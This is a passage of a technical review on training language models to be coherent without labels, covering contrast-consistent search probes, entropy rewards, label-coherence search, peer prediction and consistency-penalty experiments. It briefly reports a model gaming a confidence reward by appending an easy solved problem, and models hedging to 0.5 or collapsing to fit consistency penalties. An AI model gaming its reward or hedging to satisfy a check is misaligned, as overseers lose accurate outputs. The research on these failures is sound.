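The pair (0.5, 0.5) has the highest loss of any coherent pair, although it is the right answer for a fair coin. A model trained to state probabilities with this loss would learn to predict coin flips with certainty, which would double its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.50. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a second law of logic, because every statement is either true or false. That is reasonable for a question the model can answer, like the one about cats, but a forecaster often can't know whether a statement is true or false.

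The last two rows show that the confidence loss can also reward incoherence. A probe that gives 0.4 to both versions does better than one that gives 0.5 to both. If p⁺ is 0.7, the best value for p⁻ is 0.15, even though coherence requires 0.3.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so a probe that is wrong about every question scores as well as one that is always right. Burns and colleagues chose which end of the probe's output meant "yes" by taking whichever gave higher accuracy on the test questions. They also described a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions.

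CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly got 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7 percent. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82 percent. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

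### Any yes-or-no feature gets a perfect score

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if a question has an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Both parts of the loss would then be zero for every question, and the probe would answer "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words.

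A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, whereas the original rewards only closeness to 0. Replacing both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 minus their values reverses the probe's answer to a question without changing its loss. We can turn any probe into one that gives any answers we like, with the same loss, by doing this for selected questions.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

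In one experiment, researchers gave the model film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly. A probe that detected "Banana" alone would fail the consistency condition, because the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt end with the same word. To pass, it has to respond to the combination of word and label, for example by giving a high number to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed".

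A more realistic experiment inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

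The prompt affected the probes' accuracy even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, although such an instruction shouldn't change the knowledge stored in the model.

Burns argued in a 2022 essay that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They expect stricter logical checks to exclude crude distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person.

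The planted features were also unusually clear, and the strongest results came from a model trained mainly to predict text, which may have no settled view for a probe to find. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, were less easily distracted, but they still tended to predict Alice's opinion once the prompt had repeated it several times. The experiments also don't establish that the probes represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match.

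### What the confidence loss does

If the confidence loss only kept the probe away from 0.5, any other way of doing so should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this on Llama-2-7b by removing each part of the loss in turn.

| Questions | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
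| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The accuracy of CCS depends almost entirely on the confidence loss. Schouten and Bloem ruled out the 0.5 solution in two other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and by removing directions in which the training activations don't vary. With the consistency loss alone, neither change brought accuracy close to that of full CCS.

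Their explanation is that the confidence loss favors directions in which the activations vary a lot. In a direction with almost no variation, every text gets a number near 0.5, so every pair looks consistent regardless of its content. High-variance directions often track truth in these datasets, because the two versions of a question differ in little else. But they can also track the word "Banana" or Alice's opinion if those vary more.

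How the pairs are constructed seems to matter more than the loss. Burns and colleagues got 70.1 percent accuracy, close to the 71.2 percent for CCS, just by taking the direction in which the two versions of each question differed most. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on five datasets. CCS averaged 71 percent and random directions 64 percent. A new loss averaged 76 percent, but they used correct answers to tune it.

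Fry and colleagues also found that the probe's numbers shouldn't be read as probabilities. On one set of questions, CCS was right 98 percent of the time when applied to UnifiedQA's decoder, but only 52 percent of the time, close to guessing, when applied to its encoder. Yet the penalty had produced much more confident numbers with the encoder.

In a 2024 follow-up, EleutherAI, a research group, tested separate terms for high variance, negation consistency and agreement between paraphrases. It used the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of models that make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt but answer truthfully when "Alice" does. EleutherAI trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and measured how often they ranked true answers above false ones on Bob's hard questions. Averaged over all the models' layers, the best settings used variance without negation consistency and ranked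 64.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 61.1 percent for an equal mix of the two. EleutherAI called the effects small and the experiments largely unsuccessful, so the results give no evidence that the consistency term helps and only weak evidence that it does harm.

Schouten and Bloem propose measuring inconsistency relative to variation. They look for directions along which the sum of the activations for a question's two versions varies little compared with the activations themselves. Solving this as an eigenvalue problem gives a ranked list of directions that doesn't depend on random starting weights, and its accuracy matches that of CCS wherever CCS is reliable.

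The list can also show that a dataset contains more than one contrast. The COPA dataset consists of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The top direction tracked whether the chosen event was pleasant or unpleasant. The next one predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. But Schouten and Bloem needed the correct answers to find out which direction was which.

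A similar ratio for stated probabilities would remove the reward for shrinkage. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, we can compute

R = Σ(p + q − 1)² / Σ[(p − 0.5)² + (q − 0.5)²]

over all pairs. For the answers 0.80 and 0.40 about the Clean Rivers Bill, R is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. Moving both halfway to 0.5 divides the numerator and the denominator by four, so R is still 0.4. An honest 0.5 about a coin adds nothing to either sum and so costs nothing. If every answer is 0.5, R is zero divided by zero, which the grader has to count as a failure.

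R penalizes honest doubt less than the confidence loss does, because it scores a coherent 0.7 the same as a coherent 1. It still favors extreme answers somewhat, since a model that can't eliminate its errors can lower R by making its answers more extreme. The pairs (0.72, 0.32) and (0.97, 0.07) both have an error of 0.04, but R is 0.020 for the moderate pair and 0.004 for the extreme one. R also still gives the even-number-of-words feature a perfect score.

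Irrelevant text can affect even probes that do track truth. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that placing unrelated sentences or random characters before a statement often changed the output of CCS and other truth probes.

### Rewarding low entropy

Entropy minimization applies the same idea to what a model writes. The less the model's replies vary, as measured by the entropy formula from the section on vague answers, the higher its reward. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is 1 bit if the model says yes 50 percent of the time, 0.88 bits at 70 percent and 0 if it always gives the same answer, so this reward also penalizes honest uncertainty about a coin flip the most.

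The reward can improve accuracy because training usually strengthens the answer that is already most common. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly in 60 percent of attempts. On each of another 30, it is right in 30 percent of attempts but gives the same wrong answer in 50 percent. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 percent, although it has learned no new facts. It is now wrong every time on the other 30 questions. A majority vote over the original model's answers would also have reached 70 percent.

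Experiments in 2025 found large gains of this kind in mathematics and programming. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way without labels performed about as well as models trained on 60,000 labeled examples, or better. They warned that the method works less well where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

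Some of the improvement from entropy rewards in Qwen models may come from training bringing out habits the models already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families didn't show this pattern.

Longer training can end in collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which is similar to rewarding low entropy. Accuracy rose at first, but eventually the model gave the same final answer to every problem, which made its answers perfectly consistent, with zero entropy.

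Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) report a different failure in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They rewarded a model for confidence in the words it wrote, as measured by a frozen copy of the model. The model learned to raise its average confidence by ending its answer with an extra, easy problem that it had already solved. Updating the scoring copy along with the model prevented this.

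A model can have low entropy without committing to an answer, since one that always gives the same vague reply has an entropy of zero. The reward rules out a probability of 0.5 only when that probability is measured by how often the model says yes or no, because a model that always writes "50 percent" also has an entropy of zero.

Falling entropy is not always a sign of progress. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models trained on checkable answers and found that those whose entropy fell most were the worst calibrated. It also found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy.

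*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses a second model to score the responses of the model in training. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, and the second model scores each one by the probability it assigns to every token, or piece of a word. Responses with more probable tokens get more reward. This could help if the two models make different mistakes, because the second would assign low probability to the first one's errors.

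If the model in training writes response y with probability π(y), and a second model gives it probability q(y), the expected reward for whole responses is Σ π(y) log q(y). The model maximizes this by always writing the response with the highest q, whether that is a correct answer or a platitude. The method also penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference model, which limits this tendency but doesn't remove it.

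### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), looks for a set of labels instead of rewarding each answer separately. Given a collection of statements, it searches for the "true" and "false" labels that score highest on

α Σ log P(label i | statement i, all the other labeled statements) − number of contradictions,

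where α is a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the language model can predict each label after reading the others as examples. The search starts with a few random labels, adds more, and repairs contradictions along the way. It mostly keeps changes that raise the score, but early on it also accepts some that lower it, so as not to get stuck.

Without the term for contradictions, an uninformative labeling can score higher than the correct one. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 correct labels with 90 percent probability, given the other 99. The sum of the log probabilities is 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. If every statement is instead labeled "true", the labels are easier to predict. The model might give each one 99 percent probability, for a sum of −1.0. Wen and colleagues identified this problem and added the logical checks to prevent it.

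How well coherence checks penalize uninformative answers depends on which checks are used. In mathematics, two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be right. This rules out labeling every solution "true" but still allows labeling every solution "false". When the task is to compare two replies, exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" should be true, so giving both statements the same label fails the check.

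Unlike CCS, ICM should be able to tell a set of answers from its exact opposite. The language model has learned from its training text what "true" usually means, so a correct labeling should be easier for it to predict than a reversed one.

Wen and colleagues reported that models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels at checking mathematics and on TruthfulQA. The ICM-trained models were better at choosing the better of two replies than models trained on labels from paid human raters. This is the strongest evidence that penalizing uninformative answers can favor the truth when no outcomes are known, but it depends on the model already having the right concept.

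ICM did no better than chance when the researchers used it to recover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. If popular opinion is easier for a model to predict than truth, labels that match popular opinion may score higher than true ones. Requiring a "true" or "false" label for every statement also prevents the model from expressing honest uncertainty.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores one party's reports against another's, so the impossibility argument about scores computed from a model's own reports doesn't apply directly. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who named the method in 2005, wanted to get honest product reviews when nobody can check them.

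The simplest scheme rewards two models for giving the same answer. If one answers honestly and their judgments are correlated, the other does best by answering honestly too. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither model gains by changing its policy alone. Answering "true" to everything is also an equilibrium, and it earns a higher reward because the two models always agree.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) solved this for yes-or-no questions in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. Two models earn a point if they agree on the same question and lose a point if their answers to two different questions agree. The table is for a case where half the statements are true, each model judges 80 percent of all statements correctly, and the models' errors are independent.

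| Policy of both models | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their judgment | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say "true" if the number of words is even | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always answering "true" now earns no reward. If each model's answers depend only on its own judgments, no pair of policies earns more than honest reporting, although the models earn the same if both report the opposite of what they judge to be true.

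Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. Their mechanism counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than by chance, so "good" and "excellent" could count as a match. Honest reporting earns at least as much as any other policy and strictly more than reporting that ignores the question.

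Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) showed why such mechanisms work in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They score two sets of reports by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

which measures how much one report reveals about the other. If a model alters its reports using only its own information and random chance, this number can't increase. Honest reports in the example share about 0.10 bits. If one model replaces half its answers with coin flips, that falls to 0.02, and if it always gives the same answer, to zero.

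Mutual information handles doubt better than the confidence loss or low entropy does. A model can assign 0.5 to heads on every coin flip without a special penalty, because no other model's report could have revealed how the coin would land. Mutual information can also detect a loss of resolution, but not a loss of calibration such as shrinkage toward 0.5. If a model reports 0.65 whenever its evidence supports 0.8, and 0.35 whenever it supports 0.2, its reports still distinguish the same cases, so their mutual information with another model's reports is unchanged.

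These mechanisms need many similar questions, and each party has to follow the same policy on all of them. They also need the parties' answers to be linked only by their judgments. Otherwise, as the last row of the table shows, two models that both count words earn 0.50, almost three times the score for honesty.

Answering "I don't know" can raise scores in the same way. Suppose both models decline the questions with an even number of words and honestly answer the rest, and the grader treats "I don't know" as an ordinary answer. They agree on 84 percent of shared questions and 37.5 percent of different ones, for a score of 0.465. In *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, a paper on this kind of problem, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued that checking a random sample against the truth can take fewer resources to get honest answers.

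The independence assumption is especially doubtful for language models. Two copies of one model share every mistake that comes from its weights, and models from different companies learn from much the same text. If both models have learned a popular misconception, repeating it earns as much reward as telling the truth. A model trained on this reward could also learn to favor whatever surface feature its peers respond to, without any communication between them.

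Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored a model's answer by how much it helped another model predict a third model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be untruthful. Training it again with this score as the reward recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. The untruthful model had presumably kept most of its knowledge, so the result shows that the reward can bring back suppressed knowledge, but not that it can correct errors all the models share.

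### What each penalty favors

The penalties differ in whether they exclude empty answers, how they treat honest doubt, and what can get the best score.

| Penalty | Same empty answer every time | Honest 0.5 about a coin | What can get the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss in CCS | Excluded | Punished | Any yes-or-no feature of the questions |
| Inconsistency relative to variation | Excluded, if zero over zero fails | No cost | Any consistent feature |
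| Low entropy | Allowed | Punished if it means varying the answer | Any fixed reply |
| ICM | Depends on the logical checks | No such label | The labels the model finds easiest to predict |
| Multi-question peer prediction | Excluded | No cost | Any feature that the models share |

Only peer prediction comes with a proof that honest reporting does at least as well as the alternatives, and the proof assumes independence that language models probably lack. The other penalties favor the truth only when it is the most prominent or most easily predicted pattern. This was often true for film reviews and school mathematics, where the models could already get most of the answers right. It is less likely for a forecast about 2035, where the model may represent what commentators expect more clearly than what the evidence supports.

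A few known answers, such as an anchor set, could show which pattern a penalty has selected, but only if the candidate patterns predict different answers to those questions. One labeled question is enough to distinguish a set of CCS answers from its exact opposite. A developer needs labeled questions that Alice gets wrong to distinguish the truth from her opinion.

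## The tradeoff between coherence and informativeness in a training objective

Consistency training with an anchor set rewards a model for answering the anchored questions correctly and for keeping all its answers coherent. If coherence has too much weight, hedging can be the best policy despite the reward for accuracy. The weight at which this happens depends on what else the model can change.

### When the two aims conflict

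The probabilities that a body of evidence supports are coherent. If training scores every question against its outcome, and the model can work out what the evidence supports, the same answers are best for both coherence and informativeness, so the relative weight of the two in the objective doesn't matter. This may be why Yuan and colleagues saw no significant change in accuracy when they removed the consistency penalty from a model trained on outcomes.

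Coherence and informativeness conflict when a model makes errors it can't correct. A small model may answer "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" inconsistently because it handles negation unreliably. If it can't learn to handle negation better, it can still reduce the contradiction by making both answers less extreme. Questions without known outcomes make this worse, because training can't measure any accuracy lost by hedging on them.

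The aims can also conflict in a perfect model if the other term rewards something besides accuracy. Language models first learn to predict text, and Dragonevskiy proves that a perfect text predictor can be inconsistent. Suppose half the writers in the training text say a certain tax cut worked and half say it didn't, and that writing style identifies a writer's side 80 percent of the time. The best predictor then gives the claim that it worked a probability of 0.8 after a question in one style and 0.2 after the same question in the other. Style is evidence about what a writer will say next, but not about whether the tax cut worked. Answering 0.5 both times would be consistent, but it would raise the average logarithmic loss on this text from 0.50 to 0.69, no matter how much data the model was trained on.

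### A worked example

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p for an event A, and p varies around 0.5 from question to question with variance V. The model's answers to A and to its opposite contain independent errors, each with variance s. Training can't remove these errors. It can only shrink both answers toward 0.5 by a common factor a, and it scores only the answer to A for accuracy. If coherence has weight w, the average loss is

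V(1 − a)² + sa² + 2wsa².

The first term is the accuracy lost by moving answers away from p, and the second is the error that remains in the answer to A. The third is w times the average squared negation error, to which both answers contribute. The loss is lowest when

a = V / (V + s(1 + 2w)).

The table uses invented values, V = 0.04 and s = 0.01. With these values, the evidence typically supports a probability about 0.2 away from 0.5, and a typical error is 0.1. "Added squared error" is the increase in the expected Brier score compared with reporting p exactly.

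| Weight w | Factor a | Average report when p is 0.7 | Typical negation error | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.113 | 0.0080 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.0106 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.023 | 0.0285 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 10 cuts the typical negation error by 80 percent but more than triples the added squared error. A weight of 0.1 lowers the negation error by 4 percent and adds less than 0.0001 to the squared error. A developer who tries a small weight may therefore see almost no increase in squared error, but would be wrong to expect the same of a large weight.

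Scoring fewer questions for accuracy has the same effect as putting more weight on coherence. If training scores only a share f of the questions for accuracy, and the model can't tell which, w becomes w/f in the formula. With 5 percent of questions scored, a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 20, and the best a falls to 0.09. If no questions are scored for accuracy, a = 0 is the best choice for any positive weight.

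### Shrinkage that the errors justify

Some of this shrinkage isn't hedging. Even with no weight on coherence, the best shrinkage factor is 0.8, because the most extreme answers tend to be those that errors have pushed outward. Reporting answers unchanged would be overconfident and would raise the added squared error from 0.008 to 0.010.

The shrinkage in excess of that factor of 0.8 multiplies the answers' distance from 0.5 by a further 0.71 when w is 1 and by 0.20 when w is 10. An evaluator with known outcomes can detect this excess from the slope of the calibration curve, which is 1 when w is 0, 1.4 when w is 1, and 5 when w is 10.

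A developer can estimate how much shrinkage is justified without knowing the outcomes. Before consistency training, the average squared negation error is 2s, or 0.02 in the example, so s is 0.01. The variance of the answers around 0.5 is V + s, or 0.05, so V must be 0.04 and the right factor is 0.8. This estimate doesn't count mistakes that leave the two answers adding up to 1, such as a popular misconception, so the model probably needs more shrinkage than estimated.

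### A repair without the tradeoff

The answer to the opposite question gives a second estimate of P(A), 1 − P(not A). For the contradictory answers about the Clean Rivers Bill, 0.80 and 0.40, the two estimates are 0.80 and 0.60. Averaging them gives 0.70 for P(A) and therefore 0.30 for P(not A), the coherent pair that beat the original answers under the theorem of Predd and colleagues.

Averaging two independent errors halves their variance. The table compares this repair with others, using the same V and s.

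| Policy | Typical negation error | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.141 | 0.0100 |
| Shrink by 0.80 | 0.113 | 0.0080 |
| Always answer 0.5 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Answer only A, shrink by 0.80, and subtract from 1 for the opposite | 0 | 0.0080 |
| Average the two estimates | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Average, then shrink by 0.89 | 0 | 0.0044 |

Averaging beats every result in the first table on both measures, so the weight on coherence no longer matters. The gain depends on the errors being independent. Averaging completely removes a bias toward high numbers that raises both answers equally. But it changes nothing if the model overestimates the bill's chances in both wordings, for example by answering 0.8 and 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.7 and 0.3.

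### Why training might not find the repair

When the two questions arrive in separate sessions, the model can't see its other answer. Two people face the same problem if they must each name a number without conferring and win a prize if the numbers add up to 1. The obvious choice is 0.5. In their position paper on consistency training, Pres and colleagues describe training with a consistency reward as a cooperative game of this kind, with a separate player for each question. A language model has an advantage over the two people, because the same weights produce both answers. It could learn to turn every negated question into its plain form and answer that. To do this, it would need to know the other question but not the other answer.

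For a single pair, training on the squared negation error moves the answers in the right direction. If they are 0.80 and 0.40, it lowers both equally, toward 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1. But the next pair may add up to 0.8 and need the opposite correction. Corrections that depend on a particular wording don't carry over to new questions, while shrinking all answers toward 0.5 lowers the penalty on every pair. Training will therefore probably produce shrinkage first. If the objective doesn't include outcomes, a model that always answers 0.5 already has a perfect score, and further training won't improve it.

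When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95 percent of the answers were identical every time, so averaging the repeats improved coherence only modestly. This is some evidence that the errors are stable responses to particular questions. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same query reduced incoherence, but pairing events with a weaker logical link increased it.

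This suggests letting the model reason before it answers, so that it can ask itself the opposite question and reconcile the two estimates. Andrews and Sarkar also recommend training that encourages models to think through related events. Instructions alone may not be enough. When they told the model to forecast by counting past returns in each range and then adjusting the proportions by judgment, incoherence rose sharply.

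### Constraints, penalties and projection

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine consistency with an ordinary training objective, such as matching correct answers. The last column of the table shows what each would do in the worked example if the model could change only a.

| Method | What training does | Effect on a |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Optimizes the ordinary objective among models with no violations | a = 0 |
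| Soft penalty | Adds a weighted consistency term to the ordinary objective | a falls as the weight rises |
| Projection | Moves the model toward the nearest consistent answers | a = 0.9 for one round with fixed targets |

If a model can satisfy a hard coherence constraint only by shrinking its probabilities, the constraint forces every answer to 0.5. Pres and colleagues note that ordinary training generally can't enforce such constraints. Developers can instead apply them when the model generates answers, by discarding any that conflict.

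Soft penalties differ in how strongly they act near 0.5. The worked example uses a squared penalty, which weakens as the errors shrink, so the best factor a never reaches zero. The Dutch-book profit that Andrews proposes as a penalty is proportional to the error itself. With that penalty, if the errors follow a bell curve, the best a becomes roughly 0.8 − 0.56w, which reaches zero when the weight w is about 1.4. Above that weight, the best policy is to answer 0.5 to everything, even though training still scores every answer to A for accuracy.

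Andrews intends his penalty for "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". A regularizer is a secondary term used to select among models that do about equally well on the main objective. That role fits the small weights, which do almost no harm in the example. He also suggests having a second model propose new problems based on where the first has done badly. This would find more errors, but it could increase the pressure to hedge. If the selected questions had twice the error variance, the best factor under the squared penalty with w = 1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.40.

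Projection treats hedging differently, because the nearest consistent answers are the averaged ones, not 0.5. If the developer calculates these targets once and trains the model to match them, the best shrinkage factor in the example is 0.9, even though training uses no outcomes. The targets have to stay fixed, because if they move with the model's answers, the squared distance to the target is half the squared negation error, and projection becomes a soft penalty. Recalculating the targets after each round of training also compounds the shrinkage, so ten rounds at 0.9 give a factor of about 0.35.

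According to Pres and colleagues, the most common version of projection is to generate many answers, keep those that are consistent, and fine-tune the model on them. With free text, this can select for vagueness. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs of answers are specific and 20 are vague, and that half of the specific pairs and all of the vague pairs are consistent. The filter keeps 40 specific and 20 vague pairs, so the vague share rises from one fifth to one third. If the model learns to reproduce the filtered mix each time, the vague share reaches one half after the second round and two thirds after the third round.

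Pres and colleagues warn about such "degenerate fixed points" and propose the two safeguards described earlier. One, rewarding helpful and specific answers, corresponds to the accuracy term in the worked example. The other limits drift from earlier behavior. Suppose there are no outcomes, but training penalizes the squared change in each answer. The best factor is then 0.71 if the drift and coherence penalties have equal weight, and 0.20 if the coherence penalty has ten times as much. So a drift penalty prevents complete collapse, but a developer still has to choose the weights and has no measure of accuracy to guide the choice.

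*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains a model to judge scenarios against several rules. The model is rewarded when its verdict on the whole set of rules fits the verdicts that a frozen copy of the original model gives on each rule. These targets are fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by changing them. A separate drift penalty keeps the model close to the frozen copy on single-rule questions. The researchers had first tried fine-tuning on consistent answers, but these were hard to collect because the models contradicted themselves so often, and the results generalized poorly to new scenarios.

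### Drawing and reading a tradeoff curve

To draw a tradeoff curve, a developer trains several copies of a model that differ only in the weight on coherence, preferably with a few runs at each weight. The developer then plots their violation scores against their Brier scores on held-out questions. The developer should also take the model trained without a coherence penalty and shrink its answers by various factors. If the penalized models fall on the resulting line, the penalty has achieved no more than shrinking the answers would. If they have better Brier scores at the same level of violation, they have learned something more. Averaging the unpenalized model's answers to each pair of questions gives another useful comparison, though it takes two queries per question.

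Accuracy can't replace the Brier score here. Shrinkage keeps every answer on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change until a = 0.

A model can also lower its violation score by avoiding the cases where a rule applies. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) trained models to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using a consistency loss based on rules such as symmetry, which requires that if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second also contradicts the first. A model that never reported a contradiction would never break this rule. The researchers therefore measured violations both as a share of all examples and as a share of those where the rule applied. Both rates fell, so the models weren't merely reporting fewer contradictions.

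Published curves of this kind have few points. The closest is from Dragonevskiy, who varied the weight on a Dutch-book penalty when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The violation columns show the guaranteed profit per unit staked.

| Weight on coherence | Negation violation | Violation between question formats | Facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |
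| 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

These figures show no sign of a tradeoff. Theory predicts this when the anchor set supplies known answers, as it did for the models in the last two rows. But the last column is the percentage of right answers, so it wouldn't reveal shrinkage. The first row is also an imperfect baseline, because that model had no anchor set. A later model with the anchor set but no coherence penalty had a negation violation of 0.118, so the anchor set accounts for part of the improvement.

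Other papers describe their weight sweeps only briefly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on a reward for choosing the same answer when the options are reordered. The lowest weight gave slightly higher accuracy on one benchmark but less stable answers, and the highest was not significantly better than the middle one. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) settled on equal weights for accuracy and consistency. Putting more weight on accuracy reduced the gain in consistency, while putting less on it risked a partial collapse toward the same answer for every question.

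Adding a consistency term can also fail to improve accuracy or consistency. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), adding one to the training of a small classifier of user requests changed its accuracy from 91.6 to 90.9 percent and its consistency from 89.4 to 89.0 percent, both within noise. On a second dataset, consistency fell from 66.5 to 58.8 percent. The paper suggests that the altered copies of the requests, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words, may have added noise to the training data.

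A curve drawn through a few weights can also miss a sudden collapse between them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and adding a bonus for exploration. The paper predicted how large the bonus had to be to prevent collapse. Every run collapsed at 80 percent of that size, and none did at about 120 percent. In some settings, models that began with varied answers avoided collapse with a bonus only 50 to 88 percent of the threshold calculated for models already close to collapse. A weight that is safe for a model with varied answers may therefore be too high to let a model recover once it has started to collapse.

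## What happened to language models trained for consistency

In September 2026, Dragonevskiy published a series of experiments that are the most direct test so far of whether consistency training makes models hedge. The first training experiment included four runs with a penalty for incoherence. In two of them, the model's answers stopped tracking the truth, but hedging was only one of the ways this happened.

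### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions correctly, such as which of two rivers is longer. The penalized runs used the same material, but their loss also included the profit that a bettor could guarantee from two kinds of bet. The first is on a statement and its negation, and its profit is half the negation error. The second is on a statement that the model judges twice, in a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, and its profit is half the difference between the two probabilities.

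The control and the penalized version each had four runs of 1,000 steps. The table shows average results on material that wasn't in the training data. "Chains" are questions that require the model to combine comparisons given in the prompt. For example, if Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, the model has to conclude that Anna is older than Carl.

| | Before training | Control | With penalty |
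|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Violation between formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Facts answered correctly | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Chains answered correctly | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The control runs became much more accurate but contradicted themselves more on negation than the untrained model did. This may be shrinkage in reverse, since more confident answers also make a model's existing contradictions larger.

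The averages for the penalized runs don't show how much the runs differed. One run had a negation violation of 0.006 and still answered 85.5 percent of the facts and 97.5 percent of the chains correctly, about as well as the control. Two others did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every probability was 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and mutually consistent but no longer tracked the truth.

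The damage seems to have been worst on questions for which training supplied no answers. Excluding the best run, the penalized runs still averaged about 77 percent on the facts, the kind of question the task loss covered.

### Why confidence can also lower the penalty

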